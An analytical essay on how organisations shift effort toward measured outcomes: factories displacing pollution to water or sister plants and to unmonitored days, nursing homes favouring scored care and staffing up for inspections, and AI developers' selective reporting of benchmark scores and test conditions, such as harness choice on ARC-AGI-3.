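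This shows that a design like Greenstone's could have missed a shift to water, but it doesn't show that steel plants made that shift. In primary metals, the broader industry that includes iron and steel, Gibson found that water releases rose by 219%, while air releases fell by only 4% and releases to land on the plant's own site fell by 78%. If the plants had been swapping air pollution for water pollution, air releases should have fallen by much more. The sample of regulated plants in each industry was small, and Gibson calls the differences between industries only suggestive. Wood product makers and utilities cut air releases by more than half and seem to have shifted towards land rather than water.

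Across all industries, the rise in water releases is reasonably well supported. Plants that released nothing into the air, which the air rules should not have affected, showed almost no change in water releases. Air emissions were also flat before regulation began, so an unusually dirty year doesn't seem to have triggered it. But the rise in water releases was not statistically significant at some of the other distances that Gibson tried. The figures are also the plants' own estimates. A plant that has just installed a scrubber might study its waste water more carefully and report more of what it was already discharging, in which case reported releases would rise without any increase in pollution.

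The 105% rise in water releases is also smaller in pounds than the percentage suggests, because plants released about six times as much into the air as into water. For a plant that started with 600 pounds in the air and 100 in the water, the estimates imply 228 pounds less in the air and 105 more in the water. The increase in water releases would offset nearly half of the air reduction by weight.

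In his published summary, Gibson reports that the ratio of water to air releases rose by 177%. He uses ratios because a plant that changes how it disposes of waste might also cut its output, which could reduce both kinds of release and hide the switch. But if a plant cut its air releases by 38% and left its water releases unchanged, its ratio would still rise by 61%. Economists may reasonably call that substitution, since the plant now makes its product with relatively more water pollution, but people downstream would be no worse off. As with the invented companies Birch and Cedar, the evidence of displacement has to come from the water figure.

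Based on that figure, Gibson found that plants shifted pollution from a watched measure, air pollution near a monitor, to an unwatched one, releases to water. Plants had to publish their water releases, but regulators controlled them less strictly.

### Moving emissions to sister plants

Gibson also found that regulating an average plant raised air emissions at the same company's unregulated plants, by 13% in the working version and 11% in the published article. The average affected company had 1.4 regulated plants and 21 others in the same broad industry in counties that met the limits. In the working version, Gibson calculated that the regulated plants cut particulates by about 4,800 pounds a year and the others added about 2,700, cancelling 57% of the improvement. With the published 11%, the same calculation gives about 49%.

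The exempt power plants were probably too small to offset much of the tonnage cut at reporting plants, but these sister plants were large enough to appear in the inventory, and a company could have many of them. When Gibson repeated the test on plants in non-attainment counties but far from the monitor that recorded the violation, emissions at their sister plants did not rise. The main result lost statistical significance when he grouped plants by narrower industries, which left far fewer regulated plants to compare.

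The move may still have reduced harm, because counties that met the limits had cleaner air to begin with and, on average, about a third as many people as counties that did not. As with the power companies, though, anyone who looked only at the regulated plants would overestimate the improvement.

### Air quality on days when nobody is measuring

A plant can also change the timing of its pollution. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) studied US monitors for particulate matter, the fine dust and soot that people can breathe in. Many of these monitors need staff to collect filters and send them to a laboratory. In 1993 the EPA estimated that each site cost about $21,000 a year for a reading every sixth day and $41,000 for daily readings. From 2001 to 2013, 42% of monitors ran every sixth day, and the EPA published the calendar in advance.

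The watched measure was air quality on those scheduled days. For the other days, Zou used a NASA satellite that passes over at about 10:30 each morning and estimates how much airborne particles dim the sunlight. He used its readings for the 10-kilometre square around each of 1,193 sites. Weather and traffic don't run on a six-day cycle, so any regular difference between scheduled and unscheduled days almost certainly comes from people responding to the schedule.

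| Sites or period | Pollution on unscheduled days, compared with scheduled days |
|---|---|
| Monitors that ran every sixth day | 1.6% higher |
| The same monitors, after a month above the annual limit | More than 7% higher |
| Monitors that ran every third day | Under 0.3% higher, not statistically significant |
| Monitors that ran every day | No detectable difference |
| Monitors for toxic air pollutants with no legal limit | No detectable difference |

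Most monitors for toxic air pollutants also ran every sixth day, so the result for those pollutants suggests that people responded to the risk of a penalty and not simply to being measured. The gap also closed at sites where the authorities removed the monitor, although the six-day calendar continued elsewhere.

Individual factories are unlikely to have organised this alone, because they usually don't have last month's readings and a single plant has little effect on a county's average. Local governments do have the readings, and they face the consequences of non-attainment. When they expect bad air, many issue "Action Day" warnings that ask people to drive less and save energy. Zou found that warnings were 10% more likely to start on a scheduled day. The extra warnings amount to only about 100 of the 6,232 he studied, so they can explain only a small part of the gap. Counties with many wood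 product makers were also more likely to have large gaps. Those plants run at about 60% of capacity, so they can rearrange production more easily than a coal plant that runs around the clock.

The evidence in Zou's *Unwatched Pollution* is mostly against the idea that people moved pollution from scheduled monitoring days to unscheduled ones. Zou compared 490 sites that lost their monitor with similar sites in the same state that kept theirs. Pollution rose on the days that used to be scheduled and hardly changed on the others. People had apparently been cutting pollution on scheduled days and behaving normally the rest of the time. On the definition used here, this is a gap in conduct without displacement, because the unwatched days were no worse than they would have been without the monitor.

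The gap still makes the official figures misleading. If air is 1.6% dirtier on the five days out of six without monitoring, the average over all days is about 1.3% higher than the monitor's average. With a 7% gap, it is nearly 6% higher. A county whose monitor showed 14.5 micrograms per cubic metre, under the annual limit of 15 in those years, would have a true average of about 15.3 with a 7% gap all year. This is a rough illustration, since Zou found gaps that large only after bad months, and satellites measure a whole column of air rather than just the air at ground level.

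Monitoring every third day seems to remove most of the problem, though Zou found signs that people still responded to that schedule at sites far from any daily monitor. Random monitoring days would be harder to anticipate, but staff would have to collect filters at short notice, and local officials might still find out the dates in advance.

Officials can also affect the record by not taking a required reading. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested whether monitors run by local governments tended to shut down when those governments were forecasting bad air. Among more than 1,300 monitors, they found clusters with this pattern in 14 metropolitan areas. This is a failure of reporting rather than conduct, and it affects the watched measure itself, because the missing days are likely to be the polluted ones. The method needs no satellite data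 because it compares shutdown dates with the air quality alerts that the same governments issued to the public.

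## Nursing homes scored on some kinds of care and not others

Staff in US nursing homes turn residents in bed to prevent sores, help them eat and wash, organise activities and keep records. In 2002 the federal government began publishing scores for a few kinds of care, while state inspectors continued to check almost everything. Researchers can therefore compare scored and unscored care in the same home, using inspection reports that the home didn't write. They couldn't make such a direct comparison for power plants, because outsiders watched some plants and ignored others.

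### The Nursing Home Quality Initiative

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), a federal agency, oversees Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programmes that are the main payers for about three-quarters of nursing home residents. In 1998 it began posting the results of state inspections on a website, Nursing Home Compare. Inspectors check roughly 190 items and issue a citation for each one that falls below the minimum standard. Families found the lists of citations hard to compare, so CMS chose some aspects of care and reported each as a percentage, adjusted for how ill each home's residents were.

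In April 2002 CMS published nine of these scores for homes in six pilot states: Colorado, Florida, Maryland, Ohio, Rhode Island and Washington. In November it published ten for all 17,000 homes nationwide. According to KFF Health News' *GAO Report Calls Online Nursing Home Quality Project 'Premature'*, the scores covered bed sores, pain, physical restraints, infections and the loss of basic abilities, as well as delirium and improvement in walking among short-stay residents. The health secretary, Tommy Thompson, said that homes would "have to compete in the quality arena", according to Government Technology's *HHS Launches National Nursing Home Quality*.

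Anyone could still read the citations for the unscored kinds of care online, but doing so took more effort, as did finding an exempt power plant in the government's spreadsheets.

### Better scores and more citations

Lu (2012), in *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality*, used the initiative to test the multitask model, in which rewarding one task can draw effort away from others. After the initiative began, scored dimensions of care improved and unscored ones worsened. Lu found no evidence that homes had cut staff or other inputs, so they may have moved effort from unscored to scored care while keeping the total about the same. Consumer demand also began to respond to changes in the scores, which gave homes a reason to make this shift.

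Lu's companion paper, *How Do Nonprofits Respond to Quality Disclosure?*, describes a version of the design. It covers 5,434 homes that inspectors visited between January and September 2002. Homes in the pilot states had public scores from April, while homes elsewhere did not. Lu excluded states that already had their own report cards, then used difference-in-differences to compare inspection results in the pilot states with those in the others. Citations in the two groups moved in parallel before April, then rose in the pilot states and fell elsewhere.

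| What changed in the pilot states, relative to other states | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Residents confined to bed | Fell |
| Residents with bladder or bowel problems | Fell by about 1 percentage point, from an average of 4.6% |
| Residents who need help with daily activities, need help moving, or are depressed | No statistically significant change |
| Citations for unscored clinical care | Almost no change |
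| Citations for quality of life and administration | Rose |
| All citations | Rose by about 1.2 per inspection |

The rise in citations comes from displacement, and the fifth row accounts for nearly all of it. Lu suggests that some unscored care shares work with scored care, while the rest competes with it for nurses' time. For example, a nurse who checks a resident's skin for bed sores may also notice a rash, but she has less time to take anyone to the garden. In the multitask example, d would be negative for noticing rashes and positive for garden trips. The two effects seem to have cancelled out in clinical care.

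Nonprofit homes, about a fifth of the sample, responded to scoring much as for-profit homes did, though they had fewer citations overall. Economists have often expected nonprofits to skimp less on care that families can't see, because they have no owners who can take the profits. Nonprofits that relied more on donations did worse on unscored care, perhaps because donors also look at the scores.

The evidence has some weaknesses. It covers less than six months after the scores appeared, when homes might still have been getting used to them. Inspectors visited each home only once during the study period, so the study compares homes inspected before April with different homes inspected afterwards, although Lu found that the two groups were similar. States employ the inspectors, and if those in one or two of the six pilot states became stricter that spring, the result would look like displacement.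 But stricter inspectors would probably have cited homes for more clinical problems too, and those citations hardly changed.

The evidence on scored care is weaker. Neither of the two conditions that improved is among the seven measures KFF Health News listed at the national launch, so they may have been closely related to the published measures but not scored themselves.

Lu points out that if the scored kinds of care matter most to residents' health, concentrating on them may be a sensible use of limited staff. That depends on whether CMS chose the right measures. Families might well accept a few more administrative lapses in exchange for fewer bed sores, but probably not a loss of dignity or company.

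Grabowski and Town (2011), in *Does Information Matter?*, also used the staggered start of the scores, but looked at a longer period. They found that the initiative was generally unrelated to either quality or demand, though homes facing more competition did improve more than others. The result on demand disagrees with Lu's. Many families have little choice of home, so a home with a poor score may lose few residents. This makes a large nationwide displacement effect less likely, since homes with little to gain from a good score have little reason to neglect other care to get one.

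### When unscored care improved too

Werner, Konetzka and Kruse (2009), in *Impact of Public Reporting on Unreported Quality of Care*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They studied patients recovering in nursing homes after a hospital stay and found that, on average, both scored and unscored care improved after the scores came out. Unscored care improved most at homes that had high scores or raised their scores substantially. At low-scoring homes, it stayed the same or got worse.

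The results at the better homes suggest spillover. Nurses trained to manage pain, for example, may also get better at noticing other problems. But a new director of nursing could improve scored and unscored care together even if no one published scores, so a change in both at the same home doesn't show that one caused the other. Lu's design is stronger on this point because the pilot let her compare states with and without scores.

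The two studies disagree less than their headlines suggest. Werner and her co-authors looked at clinical care, and Lu's companion paper found no deterioration in unscored clinical care either. It did find deterioration in quality of life and administration, which involve less of the same daily work as the scored measures. The studies also cover different patients. Someone recovering from a hip operation for three weeks has different needs from someone who will live in the home for years, and what happens outside clinical care makes up much more of the long-term resident's life.

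The contrast between high- and low-scoring homes also fits the competing-tasks argument, which predicts less displacement where a firm can afford more staff. A low-scoring home may have no spare nursing hours, so extra attention to bed sores would take time from other care. A better-run home can do the extra work and perhaps learn from it. If so, the same scoring rule could cause spillover at one home and displacement at another, and an average across all homes would hide both. This explanation is a guess about staffing, because good scores may reflect good management more than spare hours.

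### Scores that the homes supply themselves

The scores themselves may be inaccurate. CMS calculates them from assessments that each home fills in about its own residents at least every three months, and the same forms help set how much Medicare pays the home. GAO's *Nursing Homes* (2002) recommended delaying the national launch, partly because earlier reviews had found widespread errors in these assessments. GAO also compared the pilot scores with inspection results. Almost a fifth of the homes with at least four very good scores and no very bad ones had recently been cited for a serious failure in the quality of care.

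Some of that mismatch is innocent. Inspectors and scores cover different things, and a home can look worse because its staff are better at spotting problems. Around that time, homes in Oregon recorded pain in close to 35% of residents on average, while homes in Mississippi recorded it in about 10%. This was probably because nurses in Oregon were better trained to recognise pain, not because residents there were in much more of it.

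Hospital bills are a better check on honesty, because hospitals have their own reasons to record why a patient came in. University of Chicago researchers compared these bills with what more than 13,000 nursing homes had reported. According to the trade publication McKnight's, the homes had failed to report 40% of hospital stays for major injuries from falls and a third of those for pressure ulcers (bed sores) over six years. McKnight's also wrote that the group's earlier work, covering 2011 to 2017, found that homes reported only 59.7% of the more serious pressure ulcers among long-stay residents who went to hospital.

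In the claims data, homes that reported a larger share of their falls also tended to report a smaller share of their pressure ulcers. Competing tasks could explain this if the staff who fill in the forms have time to be careful about only one of the two. But both measures were already public, and the comparison involves no change in scrutiny. Homes with more White residents also reported falls more fully and pressure ulcers less fully, which we would not expect from limited staff time alone.

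The scores are meant to show harms like these. Families, competitors and the government follow the scores closely, but hardly anyone outside the homes can check them. *Accuracy of infection reporting in US nursing home ratings* (2023) describes the quality measures as based mostly on unverified data from the homes. Inspectors also use the homes' own assessments to help decide where to look for problems, so a home that leaves out its bed sores may get a less thorough inspection.

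In 2008 CMS combined its information on nursing homes into an overall rating of one to five stars. Inspections count for most of the rating, and staffing levels and quality measures can raise or lower it. Yaraghi, Han and Gopal, in *Five star ratings for sub par service*, found that more and more homes had reported high performance on staffing and quality measures, which the homes reported themselves. They argue that this inflation makes the ratings misleading. Scores may also have risen because care improved, so the rise alone can't show inflation. A change in what the stars required gives better evidence.

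CMS changed the number of nursing hours required for each star rating. Ody-Brasier and Sharkey (2019), in *Under pressure*, followed homes that would lose a star unless they reported more staff. These homes tended to report more staff, but bed sores did not improve, although earlier research suggests that more nursing should reduce them.

The homes may have invented the extra hours, hired too few people to make a difference, or hired people who didn't help. Ody-Brasier and Sharkey found little support for the last two explanations. They call false reporting a strong possibility but say they have no direct evidence of it. A home with more nurses may also discover sores that it used to miss, which would hide some real improvement. Payroll records would be a better test of the reported hours, because inventing a shift is harder when the home also has to pay somebody for it.

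Homes can also raise a score without lying. The University of Minnesota School of Public Health reports on research into how nursing homes tried to improve their scores. All but one had changed how they collected or reported data, while ten had made clinical changes, such as using telehealth. Tetyana Shippee, one of the researchers, says that most homes are trying to improve care, not just their published figures. Better data collection may also make a score more accurate. But a family can't tell from a higher score whether the home improved its care or only its paperwork.

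### What homes do while inspectors are in the building

Inspections avoid this problem because outsiders look at the care, but they last only a few days. Chen and Dillender (2025), in *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality*, used daily payroll and patient records from almost every US nursing home to study what happens around inspections. At the peak, an average home had 10.2 more nurse hours and 6.6 more nursing assistant hours a day than usual. The increase was about a quarter of the normal difference between weekdays and weekends for nurses, and over a third for nursing assistants. Hours also rose for therapists, social workers, dietitians and administrators.

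Homes also reduced the number of residents. Admissions fell by 9% on the peak day, and temporary discharges, in which a resident leaves and returns within two weeks, rose by 4%. In nearly all of the additional discharges, the resident went to hospital and then came back to the same home. With fewer residents, the staff on duty had more time for each one.

Nearly all of this stopped when the inspectors left, and staff hours returned the next day to their usual level or slightly below it. Inspections are supposed to be unannounced, but there are anecdotes of homes finding out the date, and even without warning a home can call in more staff once inspectors arrive.

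The result resembles Zou's finding that air was cleaner on days when monitors ran. The main finding is that care was better than usual during the inspection and about as good as usual afterwards, with little sign that homes neglected residents at other times to make up for it. But if a home sends residents to hospital because inspectors are coming, it shifts some of the burden of a good inspection to the hospital and to people who may not have needed to go. The 4% rise in temporary discharges is small, but inspections take place every year at every home.

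Inspections also offer a direct test of whether pressure on one kind of care affects others. In the August 2025 version of their paper, Chen and Dillender followed homes after inspectors had cited them for 14 specific failings. Some citations led to lasting improvements in the care they covered, while others, which seemed to have vaguer criteria and smaller fines, did little. Chen and Dillender found limited evidence that citations improved or worsened other kinds of care. That differs from Lu's result, perhaps because a citation requires one home to fix one thing, while a public score gives every home a lasting reason to favour the scored care over other care.

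The inspection ratings still contain useful information. Chen and Dillender tested this by comparing patients who lived closer to or farther from highly rated homes, since patients tend to choose a home nearby. Across 5.6 million cases, going to a home with an above-median inspection rating reduced the chance of dying within 90 days by 0.8 percentage points, or about 5%. The link was stronger among homes that had added fewer staff for inspections. The ratings explained about a tenth of the variation in how homes affected their patients' survival. *Do Report Cards Predict Future Quality?* (Cornell, Grabowski and colleagues, 2019) used a similar method on the overall star ratings and found that patients who went to higher-rated homes had lower mortality and fewer hospital readmissions.

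A rating can rank homes reasonably well and still overstate how good they all are, as long as most of them make themselves look better by about the same amount during inspections. A family choosing between two homes can therefore learn something from it. CMS also uses inspections to decide whether a home meets the minimum standard for Medicare and Medicaid money. The rating is much less reliable for that purpose, because homes have more staff during inspections than residents usually get.

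## AI benchmark scores: are the most watched numbers reported honestly?

Nursing homes supply much of the data behind their own scores, and families cannot check figures such as the number of bed sores. AI developers also run most of the tests behind the scores they publish, but once a model is on sale, outsiders can often rerun those tests. Many people have a reason to do so because, as Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, a place at the top of the leaderboards helps AI companies win customers and sometimes hire researchers. If firms report closely watched measures honestly anywhere, they should be expected to do so with benchmark scores.

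AI developers mostly report their benchmark scores honestly. The scores are usually close to what outsiders get when repeating the test, though they tend to be somewhat higher. The more serious problems concern the conditions behind a score, such as which version of the model the developer tested and what software it ran in.

### How a score is produced

GPQA Diamond is one of the simpler benchmarks, with 198 difficult science questions and four possible answers to each. An evaluator sends the model each question with an instruction about how to answer, finds the chosen letter in the reply and counts the correct answers. Even with a test this simple, evaluators have choices to make. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own benchmark tests, compared four widely used programs for running GPQA Diamond and found that each worded the instruction differently.

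In many newer benchmarks, a model has to carry out a long task, such as fixing a bug in real software. To run these tests, the evaluator needs a harness (or scaffold), the software that gives the model its tools and controls what it can remember between steps. Epoch AI thinks the choice of harness affects scores on these tests more than any other choice the evaluator makes.

The examples below show how much these choices can matter. The example about attempts comes from *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of its new flagship model, and the others come from Epoch AI.

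| Choice | Example |
|---|---|
| Wording of the instruction, and how random the model's answers are | One OpenAI model averaged between 74% and 80% on GPQA Diamond |
| Harness | GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, changed by up to 11% |
| Interface for reaching the model | The developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on tau-bench, which simulates conversations with users |
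| Number of attempts | Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in SRE-Bench, a test of reverse engineering, in one attempt and 99.2% within four |
| Subset of the tasks | OpenAI ran 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified on its o3 and o4-mini models |

The range in the top row is no wider than chance would produce on such a small test, and Epoch AI saw similar variation when it kept every setting the same. A developer could still exploit this variation by running the test several times and publishing the 80% without mentioning the 74%.

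Skipping 23 of the 500 problems can change a model's score by only a few points, but that can be enough to change the order of a leaderboard. Suppose a model solves 334 of the other 477, which is 70%. Its score on the full set would be 66.8% if it would have failed all the skipped problems, and 71.4% if it would have solved them all. Epoch AI attributes the omission to infrastructure problems, not to a wish for a better score. Still, a reader who doesn't know about the missing problems can't allow for them.

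### What independent tests find

Epoch AI compared developers' GPQA Diamond scores with its own for the best model it had tested from each of eight developers. The models were released between 2023 and 2025. None of the published scores differed significantly from Epoch AI's. For example, OpenAI reported 85.7% for GPT-5, and Epoch AI measured 84.5%. The biggest difference in a developer's favour was 2.8 points, for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick.

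Mistral hadn't published a score, so Epoch AI used another evaluator's figure that the company endorsed. Among the other seven developers, six reported a higher score than Epoch AI measured, and the average difference across all seven was 1.1 points. Chance could easily produce a difference that small. But given Epoch AI's margins of error, a single comparison could miss a gap smaller than about four to six points, so the results are stronger evidence against large exaggerations than against small habitual ones. Repeating a test also can't reveal overlap between its questions and the model's training data, because that would raise both scores equally.

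*Close, But How Close?* (2026), Sam Donahue's project at the AI safety research fellowship SPAR, found a bigger difference. Across 194 cases in which a developer and an outsider had tested the same model on the same benchmark, the developers' scores were 5.0 points higher on average, with a margin of error from 3.5 to 6.6. The gap did not differ significantly between US and Chinese developers (Donahue 2026, *About This Project*).

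The five-point average may be unreliable. Donahue used a language model to match models and benchmarks across databases, and he found 27 problems with the method in his own audit. SPAR's *How We Built This* also gives an example in which the two scores differ by 0.2 points and wrongly calls it typical of the average. The project describes the distribution as skewed, so a few large differences may be raising the average.

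The two findings can be reconciled. Running GPQA Diamond involves few choices that could affect the score, while on a test like SWE-bench Verified the harness alone can change the score by more than five points. Developers know how to get the best results from their own models, and outside evaluators often use one standard set-up for every model, so developers' scores would probably be somewhat higher even if nobody tried to make a product look better.

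If benchmark scores are all too high by about the same amount, they can still rank models correctly, as inspection ratings can for nursing homes. The comparison is misleading when a developer puts its own best-case score beside a competitor's ordinary one.

Developers also publish scores that are worse than their competitors'. OpenAI published a table with Astra that shows the model getting 57.2% with tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge. Three models from its rival Anthropic get 65.0%, 63.8% and 63.6%. The same table gives Astra 61.2 on the Intelligence Index compiled by the testing company Artificial Analysis, behind the same three models and barely ahead of OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at 60.9.

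The attention argument would explain this without assuming that OpenAI is unusually honest. Artificial Analysis publishes the index itself, so leaving it out would have hidden nothing and might have attracted comment. One less conspicuous omission was on Artificial Analysis's coding index, where OpenAI's table has a dash for Claude Fable 5.1, which led with 70 to Astra's 67, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Anthropic had released Fable 5.1 only days earlier, so OpenAI may not have had the figure.

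The announcement also gives no score for GDPval, OpenAI's own test of economically valuable work. A missing score is harder to notice than a bad one, but OpenAI may have had other reasons for leaving it out, such as preferring newer tests.

Evaluators' choices affect the rankings too. Artificial Analysis revised its index on 4 September, the day after Astra's launch, and by 9 September it was reporting that Astra had tied with Fable 5.1 and gained six points on Sol. In OpenAI's table, the same model had been more than four points behind Fable 5.1.

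### Scores from models that customers didn't get

In April 2025, Meta promoted its Llama 4 release with a high score on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the one they prefer. The score came from an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the model developers could download. Meta acknowledged the difference, according to GizmoTechGuru's *Behind the Numbers* (2025), but denied reports that it had artificially boosted its scores. Forlini reports that Yann LeCun, previously Meta's chief AI scientist, later said the company had "fudged" the results.

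Meta's GPQA Diamond score for the same release was within three points of Epoch AI's and not significantly different. Epoch AI's result therefore supported that score, but Meta's Chatbot Arena score gave a false impression of the product, even though voters did prefer the model that Meta entered.

The operators of Chatbot Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised, and they changed their policies. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a paper by Shivalika Singh and colleagues published later that month, argued that the problem went beyond one model, because a few large developers could test several private versions on the site and publish only the best result. Meta had tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. This is selective disclosure in almost exactly Lyon and Maxwell's sense. Each published score can be accurate, but the best of 27 will usually overstate how good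 the winning version is, because luck probably contributed to its score.

The other case was OpenAI's o3. When the company previewed the model in December 2024, it said o3 had solved more than 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions, when earlier models had managed about 2%. Epoch AI, which built FrontierMath, tested the released o3 in April 2025 and got about 10%. OpenAI had used far more computing for its figure than customers would get, and the released model differed from the previewed one. Epoch AI had also used a newer version of the problem set.

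OpenAI's December results had included a lower figure close to what Epoch AI later found, so even critical coverage did not accuse the company of lying, but people remembered the 25% figure.

OpenAI funded Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark, and critics objected that Epoch AI disclosed this only after OpenAI had announced o3's score. Many of the mathematicians who contributed problems hadn't known about the funding, according to GizmoTechGuru. Outsiders who check a developer's numbers may therefore depend on that developer, as auditors do when a company pays them to check its environmental report.

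OpenAI's announcement of Astra gives more detail about test conditions. According to a note, each score is the highest the model achieved at any level of reasoning effort (how long it works before answering), and the tested set-up may differ slightly from ChatGPT. About ten of the announcement's 17 footnotes describe how OpenAI or others ran a test or which version of a model they used. OpenAI used only part of one computer-use benchmark, and the table labels that part the "offline set". The coding tests in the table no longer include SWE-bench Verified. This doesn't show whether the embarrassment over o3 caused the change.

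### ARC-AGI-3 and the two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple video games without instructions, so a player has to work out the goal and rules by trying things. Using fewer moves earns a better score. The ARC Prize Foundation, which created it, runs its own tests of models on games it doesn't publish. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, released on 3 September 2026, the day Astra launched, gives the results of the foundation's tests of the model with two harnesses. Astra scored 62.7% with one and 99.9% with the other.

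ARC Prize designed the standard harness to treat every developer's model alike. Between moves, the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write down. The other harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, uses features the developer built for its own model. It keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next, and when the record of the game gets too long, the model works from a summary instead.

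The harness affected Astra's score more than reasoning effort did. With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 96.7% at the lowest reasoning effort, far above its best result with the standard harness at the highest effort. The 99.9% run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 against $26,000.

OpenAI already knew that the harness made a big difference. In July it published *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which argued that the official harness handicapped its models by discarding their reasoning after each move and dropping the oldest part of the record when it grew too long. On the public games, Sol scored 13.3% with the official harness and 38.3% with OpenAI's. The company recommended that anyone comparing models use its settings, since they are closer to how customers use ChatGPT.

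Five weeks later, OpenAI's announcement of Astra compared scores from different harnesses.

| Model | Standard harness | Harness with the developer's features | Figure in OpenAI's table |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | About 30% (estimate) | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – | 30.2% |

The announcement's opening paragraph says that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score" and doesn't mention a harness. A footnote to the 99.9% in the table says that OpenAI ran Astra with its own harness, which "changes two settings to better match real-world performance" and doesn't specifically target the benchmark. The footnote doesn't say that the scores beside the 99.9% came from a different harness, and neither the text nor the table gives the 62.7%. The announcement also quotes an ARC Prize official saying that Astra had effectively reached human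 parity on the benchmark. According to ARC Prize's own account, this result came from the Provider Adapter.

The estimate of 30% for Sol comes from a Hacker News thread that kibae started, titled *GPT-6 Astra*. A user who said he had co-written OpenAI's July article accepted that the comparison with Sol was not like for like. He said OpenAI didn't have the figure for Sol with the new harness, but that he expected roughly 30%, which would make the improvement "more like 30% -> 99% than 8% -> 99%". Another user quoted the launch page as giving the same estimate, although it isn't in the table or its footnotes.

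Astra is a large improvement over Sol on any of these comparisons. With the standard harness, it gained about 55 points, or about eightfold. With the developer's features, it gained perhaps 70 points, or about threefold. OpenAI's table shows a gain of 92 points, or about thirteenfold. No number in the table is false. ARC Prize measured the 99.9% itself, and the harness behind it uses documented features that any developer can call. But the comparison is misleading, and readers can correct it only if they know about both harnesses.

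Anthropic's models may also have more to gain from a better harness. Strands Agents says that Opus 5 scored 99.95% with its harness, against the official 30.16%. This claim comes from the harness's maker, and the score is not directly comparable with ARC Prize's Provider Adapter result for Astra. But it is a reason to doubt that the gap of nearly 70 points between Astra and Opus 5 in OpenAI's table is a good measure of the difference between the models themselves.

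Many readers missed the condition. The Next Web acknowledged that its launch story had set Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8% without mentioning the harness. The attention argument predicts this, since the number was in the first paragraph and the condition was in a footnote. But readers learned of it quickly, because ARC Prize had published both results the same day. ARC Prize now plans to report the two harnesses separately and label each result, which should lead outsiders to watch the harness too.

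### Scores that changed after the launch

OpenAI also changed some of the numbers in the announcement after publishing it. Forlini compared archived copies of the page from 3 September. The last column of the table shows the figures on OpenAI's page two days later.

| Score | First version, 3 September | Later that day | 5 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, internal hallucination test (lower is better) | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
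| Sol, internal hallucination test (lower is better) | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| Fable 5.1, hardest FrontierMath problems | 87.8% | 78% | 87.8% |
| Sol, hardest FrontierMath problems | 83% | 80.5% | 83.0% |
| Sol, exploiting recent software flaws | 5.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |
| Fable 5.1, health questions | 56.6% | 58.1% | 58.1% |

Some of the changes favoured Astra, whose lead over Fable 5.1 on FrontierMath briefly rose from 9.8 points to 19.6. Others worked against it, since Sol's higher score on software flaws made Astra's improvement look smaller, and two Anthropic models got higher scores on health questions. By 5 September, OpenAI had restored the original figure in five of the six rows. It had also added a footnote explaining that Sol's 5.5% was partly due to a limit in the test, and that Sol scored 11.5% when it hit fewer limits.

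OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few points with the exact model version, harness and run, and that it had made fixes so that the numbers represented its best estimate. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, suggested that companies rerun tests under different conditions because a better number helps their marketing. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, was not surprised by late changes, since the model and its settings often still change in the final days before a launch. He wants companies to say what changed in the test whenever they revise a score.

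One revised score is consistent with what both the critics and OpenAI say. A draft that OpenAI sent to journalists before the launch gave Astra 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, and the published page gave 99.9%. In ARC Prize's results, 98.6% is the score at the highest reasoning effort and 99.9% is the score two levels down. OpenAI had probably replaced the top setting's score with the best score from any setting, as the note on its page allows. Choosing the best of six runs added 1.3 points, which is trivial on a benchmark where the model gets nearly everything right, but it could add much more on a test where scores vary widely between runs.

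The hallucination figure is harder to judge because nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the test. Reuel and Hardy found that Astra's system card, OpenAI's document on the model's tests, risks and safeguards, gave "barely any details about the evaluation", not even the number of questions. When a score on a public benchmark halves in an afternoon, outsiders can run the benchmark to see which figure is closer, but for an internal test they have to rely on the company.

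The Next Web reports that Artificial Analysis, using its own test, found a hallucination rate of 51% for Astra, down from 92% for Sol. The tests measure different things, so this doesn't contradict OpenAI's 4.2%. But someone who sees only the 4.2% could easily mistake it for the model's general error rate.

### Has selectivity moved to the conditions?

Developers' scores on public benchmarks mostly hold up when checked, but their accounts of the test conditions are uneven. This is the same kind of reporting gap as in the example of the manufacturer with the waste pipe. *The novelty exposed* (2026), a review of 40 technical reports on models that anyone can download, found a similar gap in how developers compare their models with others. Only 8 of the reports reran the competing models under the same set-up, and 22 copied some or all of the comparison scores from other reports. Copying may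 be the only option if a competitor's model isn't available, but readers then need to know which scores are copied. Eight of the reports included a third-party test.

A lack of staff time is a poor explanation for missing test conditions, because whoever ran the test knows which harness they used and can write it down in a minute. A lack of outside attention is a better explanation, because few readers notice when a condition is missing, even though it can change how impressive a score looks.

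Neither explanation shows that scrutiny of scores made developers less open about conditions, because developers may always have been vague about them. Epoch AI's comparison covers one model from each developer, and Donahue's is a snapshot from March 2026, so neither can show whether scores or accounts of conditions have become more or less reliable.

Developers may have become more open about test conditions. Meta's test of a special version in 2025 came to wide attention only after people had tried the released model, whereas in 2026 OpenAI published a footnote about its harness on launch day. But a few famous cases from different companies are very weak evidence of a trend, and these came to light because outsiders were already looking closely at those benchmarks. A developer that quietly chose the best of ten runs on an obscure test would probably never appear among such cases.

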